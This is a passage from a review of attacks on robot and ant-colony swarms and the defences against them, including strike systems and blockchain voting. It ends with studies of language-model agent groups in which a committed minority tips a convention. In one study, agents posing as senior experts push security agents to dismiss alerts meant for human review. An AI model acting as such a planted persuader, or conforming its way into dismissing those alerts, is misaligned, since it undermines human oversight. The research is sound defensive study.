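where λ is 0.01 and t is the time since the ant left the nest, for home scent, or the food, for food scent. Marks are therefore strongest near the place they point to, and an ant that keeps moving towards stronger scent tends to get there. The direct walk from nest to food takes about 15 seconds, and an ant's marks weaken from 1,000 to about 860 on the way. (This takes t to be in seconds. Aswale and colleagues give it in simulation steps of 0.016 seconds, but the marks would then fall below 1 before the ant had reached the food.)

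Each scent mark loses one unit of strength per second through evaporation. When an ant lays scent on a spot that already has some of the same kind, the spot keeps the higher value. Frequent traffic therefore keeps a trail fresh but cannot raise its strength above 1,000.

Every seven steps, an ant samples 32 random points near it and heads for the one with the strongest relevant scent, with an error of up to 18 degrees either way. If it finds no scent, it keeps going straight.

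### Ants that lay food scent without finding food

The altered ants, which Aswale and colleagues call detractors, lay food scent all the time, even when they have found no food. Normal ants cannot distinguish this scent from that of ants that have found food, or tell detractors from their other nestmates. Aswale and colleagues present this as an attack but note that a malfunction could have the same effect.

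In a first version, the altered ants laid weaker marks the longer they had been laying them, and after about 10,000 steps the false scent no longer misled the others. In the final version, an altered ant's marks returned to full strength whenever it passed through the nest. The altered ants gathered around the nest and covered the area with food scent at maximum strength. Unaltered ants that set out to search circled there and could not get away. The result looks something like a mill, except that the altered ants keep it going.

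The honest ants lay food scent only after finding food, so they do not strengthen the false scent. They do harm by failing to strengthen the real trail, which needs ants to come back with food. This positive feedback hardly starts if most ants never get past the false scent. The few that find food lay a trail that other ants may never reach.

*Electrically Stimulated Fire Ants*, a study of the flies that parasitise fire ants, explains that the ants stop renewing a trail as the food runs out, so the trail disappears with the food. Altered ants renew a false trail whether or not there is food.

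Deceptive scents exist in nature too. Aswale and colleagues describe "slave-making" ants that release a scent their victims mistake for an alarm. The victims panic and scatter, and the attackers enter the nest and steal the pupae, which grow up to work for them.

### What a few altered ants did to the colony

Aswale and colleagues ran each simulation for 50,000 steps and averaged 20 runs per setting. They varied the number of altered ants and how quickly the false scent evaporated compared with the real one.

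| Altered ants | Evaporation of the false scent | Food per honest ant | Honest ants that delivered any food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no false scent | 21.74 | not given |
| 4 (0.39%) | never | about 1.1 | not given |
| 32 (3.13%) | normal rate | 0.14 | 13.1% |
| 128 (12.5%) | 5 times normal | about 0.12 | not given |
| 512 (50%) | never | 0.02 | 2.2% |

With a false scent that never evaporated, four altered ants cut food per honest ant to about 5% of normal. The altered ants' share of the colony is only coincidentally close to the 0.4% of dissenters that Yllanes and colleagues estimated for very large flocks, because the ants' figure depends on a permanent scent, which dissenters in a flock don't have.

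With ordinary evaporation, 32 altered ants reduced food collection by a factor of about 150. The 13.1% of honest ants that delivered any food averaged little more than one trip each, and nearly all of them made their deliveries in the first fifth of the run. Most found the food before the false scent had spread, brought it back and could not get out again.

Ants that found food nearly always brought it home, because they then followed home scent, which the altered ants did not interfere with. The attack works only on ants leaving the nest.

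The layout favours the altered ants. Every unaltered ant has to start from the one nest, so false scent in a small area affects the whole colony. The altered ants also start facing the food, a choice that Aswale and colleagues made after promising early trials. Disrupting a colony with several nests or food sources might take many more altered ants. The simulated ants follow scent more or less compulsively, whereas a robot could have other ways to search.

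### Why marks outlast the ants that made them

False marks persist, like real ones, because scent evaporates slowly. At the published settings, a full-strength mark takes 1,000 seconds to evaporate and a run lasts only 800 seconds, so an altered ant could mark a spot once near the start and the mark would still be there at the end. Aswale and colleagues did not test removing the altered ants partway through a run, but the existing scent would go on attracting unaltered ants for some time. In the e-puck swarm, by contrast, a robot with failed motors stopped influencing the others as soon as its signals stopped. An operator has to clear false marks as well as find whoever made them, and this applies to any shared medium, including one in which AI agents leave messages for each other.

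Faster evaporation greatly weakens the attack. At five times the normal rate, a full-strength false mark lasts 200 seconds, and Aswale and colleagues needed four times as many altered ants to do about the same damage. The honest ants began to do better somewhere between five and ten times the normal rate. When the false scent vanished almost at once and very few ants were altered, nearly all the honest ants delivered food, and the total delivered rose steadily throughout the run.

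An operator could not simply copy this remedy, because in the simulations only the false scent evaporates faster. If honest and altered ants use the same scent, faster evaporation will shorten the life of the real trails too. A colony with a distant food source might then lose its trail between one ant's visit and the next. The simulations do not include a shared scent, so they do not show whether any single evaporation rate would stop the attack and still let the colony feed itself.

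### A scent that warns other ants

As a defence, Aswale and colleagues gave honest ants a cautionary scent to lay over suspicious trails. They wanted something that required no extra memory or learning beyond a simple counter, which they call patience. It works like this:

1. An honest ant sets out with full patience, which runs down while it follows food scent without finding food.
2. It lays cautionary scent all the way, and the marks get stronger as its patience falls.
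3. Where the cautionary scent is stronger than the food scent, honest ants ignore the food scent.
4. Patience returns to its maximum when the ant finds food, and it gradually refills in places with no food scent.

The strength of a cautionary mark is 1000 × e^(−λρ), where ρ is the ant's remaining patience and λ is again 0.01. An ant that has just set out has the maximum patience of 250 and leaves marks of about 82. Their strength rises to 368 when its patience falls to 100, and to 1,000 when it has none left. A single ant that has run out of patience can therefore match the strongest false scent. When many ants are circling in the same small area, their warnings soon cover it, and they leave to look for other trails. On a real trail, ants find food quickly, so they keep most of their patience and leave only weak warnings.

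Against 32 altered ants with ordinary scent, the best settings raised the harvest from 0.14 to more than 8 pieces per honest ant, and more than 96% of honest ants found food at least once. The harvest was still well under half of the 21.74 pieces per honest ant expected without an attack. Against 128 altered ants whose scent evaporated five times as fast, 87% of honest ants found food, and the harvest was almost 8 pieces per honest ant.

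The harvest fell to between 1 and 5 pieces per ant when maximum patience was very low or very high, or when patience took too long to refill. Aswale and colleagues attributed this to ants becoming too cautious and doubting real trails as well as false ones. They tested only colonies under attack, so their results do not measure how much food a healthy colony would lose by using the defence.

The defence failed completely when half the colony was altered and the false scent never evaporated. The unaltered ants ended up in a ring around the nest, laying warnings that could not permanently cancel the false scent because the warnings themselves evaporated. They collected an average of 0.35 pieces of food each, and few found food a second time.

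Aswale and colleagues wanted a tool that altered ants would find hard to exploit, but the altered ants in their simulations never lay cautionary scent. Altered ants that could lay it might close off the real trail instead of building a false one.

Researchers have also used repellent marks for ordinary foraging. In *ColCOSΦ* (2019), a test of artificial scents with a real robot, the robot went only to places with food once it could mark unrewarding branches with a short-lived repellent, in addition to using two attractive scents. In *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms*, Pena-Caballero, Tarawneh and Lu (2026) had 16 simulated robots mark places they had already searched, so that others would look elsewhere. When items were scattered randomly, the robots took 704 seconds to find the last tenth of them, compared with 901 seconds using an earlier method. When items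 were in a few large clusters and many small ones, this took 1,021 seconds, compared with 775 using the earlier method. None of these robots was altered, but one that falsely marked a rich area as already searched could presumably keep the others away from it.

### Robots that send others to a trap

In *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, Luna and Lu (2025) simulated a version of the attack with robots that use digital trails. A robot that finds many items in one place may report the coordinates at the nest as a waypoint, which other robots can pick up before they leave. Each waypoint's strength starts at 1 and decays exponentially, and the waypoint disappears from the list once its strength falls below a threshold. Robots can also return to the last place where they found something themselves, or search at random.

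Altered robots report false waypoints that lead to "capture sites". An unaltered robot that reaches a capture site takes no further part in the run. Luna and Lu took the idea from hunters who drove buffalo over cliffs. Unlike the circling ants, a captured robot cannot return to correct the false report.

Twenty-four honest robots foraged in an arena 10 metres by 10 metres with eight clusters of items. The swarm collected about 85% of the items without altered robots, 57.9% with 10% altered robots (only two or three), and 43.7% with 50%.

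The damage is much smaller than in the ant colony, where 3% of the members cut the harvest by more than 99%. The robots could still find items by themselves, and a false waypoint affected only those that followed it, whereas the ants had to cross the false scent every time they left the nest. The two studies also measure different things, since a robot swarm can collect many items before it loses its members, and a fixed supply limits how much even an undisturbed swarm can collect.

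The harm altered robots cause seems to depend a good deal on how often the swarm uses waypoints. In a preliminary experiment with 25% altered robots, Luna and Lu varied how readily all robots, honest and altered, laid waypoints. At one of the more frequent settings, the swarm lost 92.5% of its honest robots and collected 62% of the items. At the least frequent setting, it lost 14.3% of its honest robots and collected 73% of the items. This suggests that a swarm under attack may do better by sharing less information, though the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from fewer false waypoints or from less use of waypoints overall.

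### Checking trails by origin and travel time

A robot that reaches a capture site cannot report it, but its absence is a warning. Luna and Lu based their defence on robots that fail to come back on time:

1. The nest groups waypoints that are close together. It uses DBSCAN, a standard method that builds clusters from points within a set distance of each other, here the range at which a robot can detect items.
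2. It links any clusters that contain waypoints from the same robot. If robot 4 has reported places in two clusters, both belong to one group, along with every other robot that has reported places in either.
3. It estimates how long a trip to each waypoint should take, based on the distance and the robots' average speed.
4. If a robot that follows a waypoint is not back by then, every robot linked to that group gets a strike. A robot with five strikes has to leave the swarm for the time being.
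5. If the missing robot turns up late, the linked robots lose a strike or, if they have already had to leave, may rejoin. The nest also raises its estimate for that trip.

Suppose a trip should take 60 seconds, but an obstacle delays an honest robot and it returns after 80. The linked robots get a strike at 60 seconds and lose it when the robot returns. If the robot has instead driven into a capture site, it never returns and the strike remains.

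The grouping is needed because each lasting strike usually requires the loss of one honest robot. If the nest counted strikes against each robot separately, catching one altered robot might take five such losses. Catching 12 would then take 60, but the swarm has only 24 honest robots. When altered robots send others to the same capture sites, their waypoints cluster, and one loss counts against all of them.

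The defence reduced the number of captured robots by up to 66%. Luna and Lu also report that it improved foraging by 16% when 10% of the robots were altered and by 12% when 50% were. The swarm collected about 74% and 56% of the items if these gains are in percentage points, or about 67% and 49% if they are relative. All four figures are well below the 85% that an undisturbed swarm collected.

Most of the losses came early. With 50% altered robots, captures peaked in the fourth minute at 2.6 per minute, more than a tenth of the honest robots, and were close to zero after 16 minutes. Luna and Lu see this fall as a sign that the defence had neutralised the threat, but it may be partly because fewer honest robots were left to capture.

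The defence acted more slowly when few robots were altered. With 10% of the robots altered, isolations peaked at 0.066 per minute in the eleventh minute. Even at that peak rate, there would have been only about one isolation in the first 16 minutes, so isolation may not be the main reason captures declined in those runs. The decline was sharper with more altered robots, which also gave the nest more strikes to act on.

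Obstacles could delay unaltered robots and lead to false accusations. Luna and Lu tested this with 25% of the robots altered and up to 16 obstacles, placed at random or in a ring. The number of false accusations hardly changed, and the share of items collected reached 66% with 16 obstacles. Letting late robots clear the others probably helped.

The scheme relies on knowing which robot laid each waypoint. A robot that could change its identity would escape its strikes, and one that could report under another robot's identity could get an honest robot expelled. Even with reliable identities, an honest robot that happens to find items near a false waypoint can be grouped with altered robots and then receive their strikes as well.

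A chemical trail does not identify who laid it, so ants, or robots that use such trails, could not use this defence. The defence also needs a place to store and compare the records. According to Pena-Caballero and colleagues, a central server at the nest creates the waypoints in the foraging system that Luna and Lu use. The server makes the checks possible, but it also gives an attacker a single target, which a swarm without a central controller would not have.

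## Stubborn and lying robots in group decisions

In the foraging swarms, each robot chose its own destination. Other tasks require the whole group to make one choice, as the cockroaches did when they settled under a single shelter. A few members can spoil such a choice just by sending misleading messages.

In a best-of-n problem, the robots in a swarm must agree on the best of n options, each using only its own noisy measurements and messages from nearby robots. For example, they might have to decide which of several chemical spills to contain first. In a common laboratory version, the robots drive over red and blue tiles and must agree which colour covers more of the floor.

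### Three ways to change one's mind

In many designs, a robot supports one option at a time, and the more highly it rates that option, the longer it advertises it. Robots therefore hear more often about good options. What they do with the messages depends on their local rule:

1. Copying: the robot adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour. Researchers also call this the voter model or direct switching.
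2. Local majority: the robot adopts the opinion that most of its neighbours hold.
3. Cross-inhibition: a robot that hears an opposing opinion becomes undecided and stops advertising. It then adopts the next opinion it hears.

Suppose a robot supports blue and six of its ten neighbours support red, all advertising equally. Under copying, one message has a 60% chance of turning it red. The majority rule always turns it red. Under cross-inhibition, one message cannot turn it red, and two messages have a 36% chance of doing so (0.6 × 0.6).

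Engineers took cross-inhibition from honeybees, which give a "stop signal" to bees advertising a rival site when choosing a nest. It needs no more communication than copying, whereas the majority rule requires a robot to collect several opinions before each decision. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers* that robots that pool many neighbours' opinions normally decide faster and resist stubborn robots better than robots that read one opinion at a time. But more pooling is not always better, since groups in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (2023) could reach their highest accuracy with only moderate effort from each member.

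### Why a few stubborn robots can paralyse copying

A stubborn robot keeps broadcasting one opinion and ignores all replies. Researchers also call it a zealot, and they call a group of zealots with the same opinion a committed minority. In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) tested how stubborn robots affect a swarm of 100 Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating and exchange infrared messages over about 10 centimetres. The swarm started evenly split between two equally good options, with the same number of stubborn robots on each side.

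| Stubborn robots | Rule of the others | Result over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Copying | Undecided most of the time, with unstable majorities |
| 20 | Copying | No agreement |
| 20 | Cross-inhibition | Quick and lasting agreement |
| 30 | Cross-inhibition | Large majorities, but the swarm changed sides more than once |

Copying is fragile because it gives the larger group no advantage. When a red robot and a blue one meet, each is equally likely to convert the other. Only the stubborn robots have a steady influence, and they pull the swarm back towards an even split. A small swarm may still reach agreement by chance, but the agreement soon breaks down.

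Cross-inhibition adds positive feedback. Members of the smaller camp hear opposing opinions more often, so a larger share of them become undecided. Most of the messages they hear next come from the larger camp, so that camp grows.

For two equally good options, Reina and colleagues derived the stable outcomes of cross-inhibition in a very large swarm:

x = ½(1 − 3z ± √(5z² − 6z + 1))

Here z is the share of the swarm made up of stubborn robots on each side, and x is the share made up of ordinary robots supporting one option. With 20 stubborn robots in 100, z is 0.1 and x is either 0.69 or 0.01. Counting the stubborn robots, about 79 robots end up on one side and 11 on the other, and ten are undecided. With 30 stubborn robots, the larger side has only about 66, so chance can overturn its majority more easily. The expression under the root reaches zero when z is 0.2, when 40% of the swarm is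 stubborn. Above that share, the only stable outcome is an even split.

### One set of equations for three disturbances

Stubborn robots need not be balanced, and they are not the only source of misleading information. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, put three disturbances into the same equations. They call a robot's change of mind "asocial" when it rests on information that does not reflect what its peers think. The share of updates that are asocial is η, and s is the share of those that favour option A. Each disturbance gives these two numbers a different meaning:

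- Stubborn robots: η is their share of the swarm, and s is the share of them that support A.
- Corrupted messages: η is the share of messages that an attacker intercepts and alters, and s is the share of altered messages that support A.
- Independent discovery: η is how often a robot ignores its neighbours and adopts an option it has found by itself. The easier A is to find, the higher s is.

Let a, b and u be the shares of robots that support A, support B and are undecided, and let q_A and q_B be the qualities of the options. For copying, where nobody is undecided, the equation is:

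- Rate of change of a = (1 − η)ab(q_A − q_B) + η(sb − (1 − s)a)

The part with (1 − η) describes meetings between ordinary robots, which favour the better option because its supporters advertise more. The part with η describes the disturbance. Cross-inhibition needs two equations:

- Rate of change of a = (1 − η)a(q_A u − q_B b) + η(su − (1 − s)a)
- Rate of change of b = (1 − η)b(q_B u − q_A a) + η((1 − s)u − sb)

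In the model, supporters of A recruit undecided robots (the term au) and become undecided when they meet supporters of B (the term ab). An asocial message works like any other, so it makes a robot with the opposite opinion undecided.

For example, a swarm of 100 robots might include ten stubborn ones, two supporting A and eight supporting B. Then η is 0.1 and s is 0.2. An attacker who altered 10% of all messages, making 80% of the altered messages support B, would produce the same values. In this example, A is slightly better, with a quality of 1 against B's 0.92.

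With copying, the share a of ordinary robots that support A stops changing when 0.072a(1 − a) + 0.02(1 − a) − 0.08a = 0, which gives a ≈ 0.37. The other 63% support B, although without the stubborn robots all the ordinary robots would have ended up supporting A.

With cross-inhibition, the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, 89% of the ordinary robots support A, 1% support B and 10% are undecided. In the other, 98% support B and almost all the rest are undecided. A swarm that has already agreed on A stays with it despite the eight stubborn opponents, but a swarm that starts evenly split goes to B. Cross-inhibition therefore protects a decision the swarm has already made, whether right or wrong.

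The equivalence holds only for averages, because the equations are a mean-field model, in which each robot responds to the average of a very large group instead of to particular neighbours. A stubborn robot stuck in a corner influences only those that pass by, while an attacker who alters messages may reach the whole swarm. Zakir and colleagues accept that the model can miss such differences in small or spread-out swarms. The equivalence also depends on how often stubborn robots broadcast. In the model by Reina and colleagues, stubborn robots advertise a poor option less often than a good one, as ordinary robots do, but a liar would have no reason to do so.

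### Which rule withstands which bias

Zakir and colleagues compared copying and cross-inhibition, but not the majority rule, in simulations of 100 Kilobots and in 24 trials with 50 real ones. These were the main patterns:

| Asocial updates | Copying | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually finds the better option, but slowly | Agrees quickly, sometimes on the worse option |
| Favour the better option or neither | Weak majorities or deadlock unless such updates are rare | Clear majority over a wide range |
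| Favour the worse option | Deadlock, or a majority for either option | Clear majority, sometimes for the worse option |

In one set of simulations, robots had to find the more common floor colour, and they made asocial updates by adopting the colour of the tile beneath them. When the colours covered 52% and 48% of the floor, copying produced a stable majority only if no more than about 5% of updates were asocial. At 55% and 45%, the limit was about 10%.

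Cross-inhibition tolerated about 40%, the same as for balanced stubborn robots in the earlier model. This fell to about 17% when an asocial update, based on the robot's own sensor, switched it straight to the other opinion instead of making it undecided. The undecided state thus provides much of the protection.

In another set, quality was independent of tile colour, so the better option could be the harder one to find. When only 5% of updates were asocial and the options had qualities of 1 and 0.92, copying left the swarm evenly split if about a quarter of the asocial updates favoured the better option. Cross-inhibition always produced a majority, but not always for the better option.

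The real robots followed the same trends, with small deviations when some got stuck near the walls. Each combination of rule, quality and bias had only three trials, too few to measure how often each rule goes wrong. All the asocial updates in these experiments came from independent discovery, so the evidence that stubborn robots affect real swarms similarly comes from earlier trials by Reina and colleagues. The claim about corrupted messages is based here on the equations.

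Cross-inhibition was generally faster than copying in these tests, and its speed hardly changed as the swarm grew, while copying slowed down. Both rules had more trouble when there were more options. Cross-inhibition still produced large majorities among five options when fewer than about 15% of updates were asocial, but it reached deadlock sooner than with two. Robohub's *robust distributed decision making in robot swarms* describes tests with 400 Kilobots in which an undecided state similar to the one in cross-inhibition slowed agreement but helped robots avoid adopting the random opinions of malfunctioning ones.

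Copying under bias mostly causes a loss of liveness (the swarm fails to decide), whereas cross-inhibition risks a loss of safety (the swarm may decide wrongly). Which is worse depends on the task. Zakir and colleagues suggest that prolonged indecision can be useful when a human operator is watching, because it signals that the options are close in quality. A swarm fighting a fire without supervision may do better to choose a slightly worse place to start than to choose none.

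### When miscommunication improves a decision

A swarm that uses copying can correct a wrong decision, because supporters of the better option advertise more and gradually persuade the others. Cross-inhibition can leave the swarm stuck with the wrong decision. *Miscommunication between robots can improve group accuracy in best-of-n decision-making* (Zakir, Dorigo and Reina, 2023) investigated whether communication errors could help the swarm recover.

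The equations show how this can happen. Let the qualities be 1 and 0.82, and let robots use cross-inhibition while some of their messages are corrupted:

| Corrupted messages | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| 10%, half for each option | 94% support the better option, or 93% support the worse one |
| 30%, half for each option | 74% support the better option |
| 30%, all for the worse option | Everyone supports the worse option |

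With 10% corruption, the swarm can stay with either option. As balanced corruption increases, it keeps renewing support for both options, and the better option gains more from that support because its supporters advertise more. At about 27% corruption, agreement on the worse option stops being stable, and the swarm moves to the better option regardless of its starting state.

Errors can also help a swarm by randomly pushing it out of a bad decision, but this effect is different, because the bad decision no longer holds even in a model without chance. Reina and colleagues found the same effect with balanced stubborn robots. However, the majority for the better option shrinks as corruption increases, and with enough corruption the swarm no longer agrees on anything. The benefit also depends on the errors being fairly even. An attacker who corrupts just as many messages but makes them all favour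 the worse option can remove the right decision instead of the wrong one, as the last row of the table shows.

### Giving less weight to opposing messages

Cross-inhibition limits the damage from false messages without trying to recognise them. Alternatively, each robot can give less weight to messages it has reason to doubt. *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi, 2022) presents such a filter for simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor was mostly black or mostly white.

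Each robot keeps a running estimate g of the group's opinion, from 0 for black to 1 for white. When it receives an opinion m, which is either 0 or 1, it updates the estimate:

New g = (1 − w)g + wm

In the simplest version, the weight w is always 0.1. In the filtered version, w is 0.1 × (1 − |m − g|), so an opinion m gets more weight the closer it is to the current estimate g. If g is 0.8, a message for black lowers it to 0.72 with the fixed weight but only to 0.784 with the filter.

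Wise and colleagues tested groups of 100 robots in which 0 to 90% were malicious and always broadcast the wrong answer. They used their largest weight setting, which gave the fastest decisions. Raising the malicious share from 0 to 90% reduced accuracy by only about 13% with fixed weights and 15% with the filter, and decisions took about half a minute longer in both cases. The filter made no statistically significant difference.

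The malicious robots started next to one another, the honest robots formed their own cluster, and most robots decided before the two groups had mixed. As Wise and colleagues suggest, many honest robots may therefore have received hardly any false messages, so the result does not show that a swarm can tolerate 90% lying robots. They also suggest that a running average may already give enough protection without the filter. The filter favours whatever a robot already believes, so it will discount true messages if false ones arrive first.

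### Making robots pay to report

The rules described so far do not identify lying robots, which can keep sending messages indefinitely. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) proposed identifying and excluding them with a blockchain, a shared record of messages grouped into blocks. Every robot keeps a copy, and each block contains a code computed from the previous block, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The record can also hold a smart contract, a program that all the robots run and whose result they accept.

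Wise and colleagues objected that the 2018 version needed messages 40 times as large as usual and made robots spend scarce computing power on adding blocks. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, reduced the computation by having robots on a fixed list take turns adding blocks. Their robots were Pi-pucks, which are e-pucks with a small added computer, and they estimated the share of white tiles on a floor, which was actually 25%.

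The scheme makes false reports expensive:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. When the contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. This is the swarm's first estimate.
3. In each later round, it discards reports that are too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots with accepted reports get their 40 tokens back and share the tokens of those whose reports it discarded.
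5. Every robot also receives 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an income that lets everyone start but soon becomes rare.

If three reports are discarded in a swarm of 16, for example, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens, or about 9.2 each. A robot that keeps sending outliers soon has too few tokens to report.

Strobel and colleagues ran 24 robots, up to nine of which were Byzantine and always reported 0%. Even with nine, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points in simulation and with real robots. When a quarter of each group was Byzantine, the median error stayed below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for a plain average. In simulations of up to 120 robots with the same proportion, it stayed below 3 points. Decisions took longer with more Byzantine robots because the contract had fewer usable reports.

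The scheme can also punish honest robots. In one long simulation, two of them sent poor estimates at the start, when they had seen few tiles, and earned much less than the other honest robots from then on.

Strobel and colleagues say that reports are discarded if they differ from the average by more than 20 percentage points, but a later description by Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues gives the limit as 10. The narrower limit fits the results better. If six of 24 robots report 0% and the others correctly report 25%, the first average is 18.75%, so a limit of 20 points would not exclude the false reports.

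### Voting robots out

The token economy assumes that the same robots stay in the swarm throughout. In 2026, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues designed a scheme for open swarms, which robots can join during the task. Newcomers can join without the swarm's approval, but members vote on whom to remove. A newcomer cannot vote until it has submitted a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten in the experiments.

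About every eight minutes, each robot with a vote checks the others' recent reports. It flags groups of three or more robots that send nearly identical values or, if it finds none, robots whose reports are far from the average. If at least half the voters, and no fewer than five, call for a removal, each voter submits a list of suspects. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it. Each voter can use its own private method to pick suspects, so an attacker cannot keep its reports just inside a published limit, as the smarter Byzantine robots did against the older filter. In the experiments, however, all the honest robots used the same method. Byzantine robots with a vote use it against the honest robots whose reports are closest to the average.

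Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues tested the scheme in hour-long simulations that started with 12 robots, with ten runs per setting:

- Four of the 12 were Byzantine, and three newcomers, each equally likely to be honest or Byzantine, replaced every removed robot. A waiting period of ten estimates led to fewer wrongful removals than a period of one. When the Byzantine robots reported values just below the average, they still made up about a third of the swarm, but its error stayed within 5 points.
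- All 12 were honest, and every newcomer was Byzantine. With a waiting period of one, the newcomers voted out honest robots and eventually made up the whole swarm. With a period of ten, their share peaked at 80% and then fell below 33%.
- All 12 were honest, and half the newcomers were Byzantine. With a period of ten, the swarm almost doubled in size and removed nearly all the smarter Byzantine robots, but it also removed many honest ones.

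In the last 15 minutes of every run, the researchers added no new Byzantine robots so that they could measure removals without fresh arrivals. The recovery from 80% therefore does not show that the swarm could have withstood a continuing stream of them. The researchers also ran one demonstration with real robots for each of four settings, starting with eight robots. Swarm size changed much as it did in matching simulations.

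### Identity, communication and the share of honest robots

Cross-inhibition and the weighting filter do not require a robot to know who sent a message, which suits very simple machines. But neither rule would detect one robot broadcasting far more often than it should, or posing as several.

The token economy requires each robot to have only one identity, because a robot that could register under ten names would receive ten incomes. Strobel and colleagues avoided this problem, known as a Sybil attack, by fixing the membership at the start. The voting scheme limits such attacks by tying most new arrivals to removals. This slows an attacker but does not prove that two newcomers are different robots, and somebody or something still has to enforce the limit.

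The blockchain required only modest communication in the tests. Over ten hours, the record of a swarm of 120 robots grew to 73.6 megabytes, and the software raised a robot's average processor use from about 5% to 31%. A swarm of eight in a large arena still reached agreement even though each robot was connected to an average of only 0.24 others at a time. Long separations are more dangerous because an attacker may gain control of a cut-off part of the swarm. New blocks appear at least 15 seconds apart, so the method suits shared estimates better than split-second coordination.

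Removing the wrong robots can also stop the blockchain, because only the original members can add blocks in the voting scheme. When Byzantine newcomers voted out too many original members, the blockchain stalled, which stopped all further votes and estimates.

Any such blockchain fails if more than half of the robots that maintain it are Byzantine, but the filter in the token economy can fail with a smaller share. If the limit is 10 points and honest robots report 25%, the first average falls below 15% when more than 40% of the robots report 0%. The contract then starts to discard the honest reports. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues saw a similar failure when they started with a swarm that was half Byzantine and added only honest robots. The false reports had already pulled the estimate towards zero, so the contract treated every honest newcomer as an outlier.

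In the voting scheme, the share of honest robots among the voters matters more than their share of the whole swarm, so the swarm could recover even after 80% of its members had become Byzantine. But the waiting period only delays a hostile newcomer, which can earn a vote by reporting accurately ten times and then use it against honest members.

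## Language-model populations with a committed minority

A few stubborn robots can keep a swarm from agreeing, or pull it towards the wrong option. Researchers have since run similar tests on groups of agents controlled by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The altered agents again follow a very simple rule, which is to give the same answer every time, but the ordinary agents' rule is much harder to write down.

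A robot's local rule is usually a few lines of code, such as "adopt the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour", but a language-model agent's local rule is the model's response to the agent's instructions and remembered interactions. As Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, software assembles a text at each step from the agent's instructions, its memory of earlier interactions, the current task and any messages it has received. The agent has no stored opinion outside this text, which the model converts into probabilities for different replies. The software then draws one reply according to those probabilities.

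Anyone who can edit the instructions can alter this rule without changing the model, and two models may respond differently to the same text. A researcher who cannot read the rule can still measure it by recording how often the model gives each reply to each kind of memory. Chen and colleagues are therefore probably too pessimistic in concluding that, before the agents interact, nobody can calculate how such a group will change.

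### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave groups of 24 agents a simple coordination task. At each step:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a "name" from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ.
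4. Both keep a record of their last five interactions, which goes into their next prompt.

The instructions never mention a group, and agents are rewarded only for agreeing with their partner. Groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 agents did the same.

Some letters won more often than others, even when a lone agent had no measurable preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% of the time in their third. The preference arose because agents reacted differently to failure depending on which letters they had played. An agent that played M, met Q, switched to Q and then met M went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Positive feedback then strengthened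 the preference, because agents that met M more often also played it more often.

The collective bias also depends on the number of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction could amplify a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect did not simply grow or shrink with group size.

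Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group holds a convention by letting it settle on one of two letters and then introducing a committed minority that always played the other. Experiments with people had pointed to a threshold of about 25% for overturning a convention. Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2 70B. It was lower when a group had settled on its less favoured letter, and Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned that letter without any committed agents. The results are only loosely comparable across models because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others and their agents remembered three interactions instead of five.

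Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. When they described the setup to a model and questioned it, the model identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model in their own tests described a game between two players, not a group. If each agent then stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. They added that a committed minority would not be able to overturn the outcome if the group were replaying it from memory.

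The reply is convincing about tipping. The models may well have learned from their training data to repeat a successful choice and switch after a failure, but that is still a local rule, and the group's behaviour has to come from the interactions.

### Twelve agents sorting security alerts

The letter a group adopts has little consequence, but *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task in which one answer could do damage. Twelve agents act as security staff and must either escalate an alert, which keeps it open for human review, or dismiss it. Within a run, every agent gets the same alert every time.

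Each round has 12 random pairings, so each agent decides about twice. Partners choose without seeing each other's current answer, and each then adds both answers to its five-item memory. The scoring is the same as in the naming game, so the agents are told to conform, and the experiment tests which answer they converge on.

After 15 normal rounds, the program replaces k of the 12 agents with altered ones that always dismiss. In the main tests, the altered agents appear as senior experts and give the same persuasive reason for every dismissal. All the agents run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

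Two of the alerts look much the same to an agent working alone. Both describe a data transfer to an approved backup company. In one, a minor record is missing. In the other, that record has arrived late and matches. These are the shares of decisions to dismiss, with no altered agents:

| Alert | One agent alone | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 39% | 26% |
| Record arrived late | 34% | 54% |

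A 4-point gap reversed and grew to 28 points. In groups of 24, the figures changed by at most one point.

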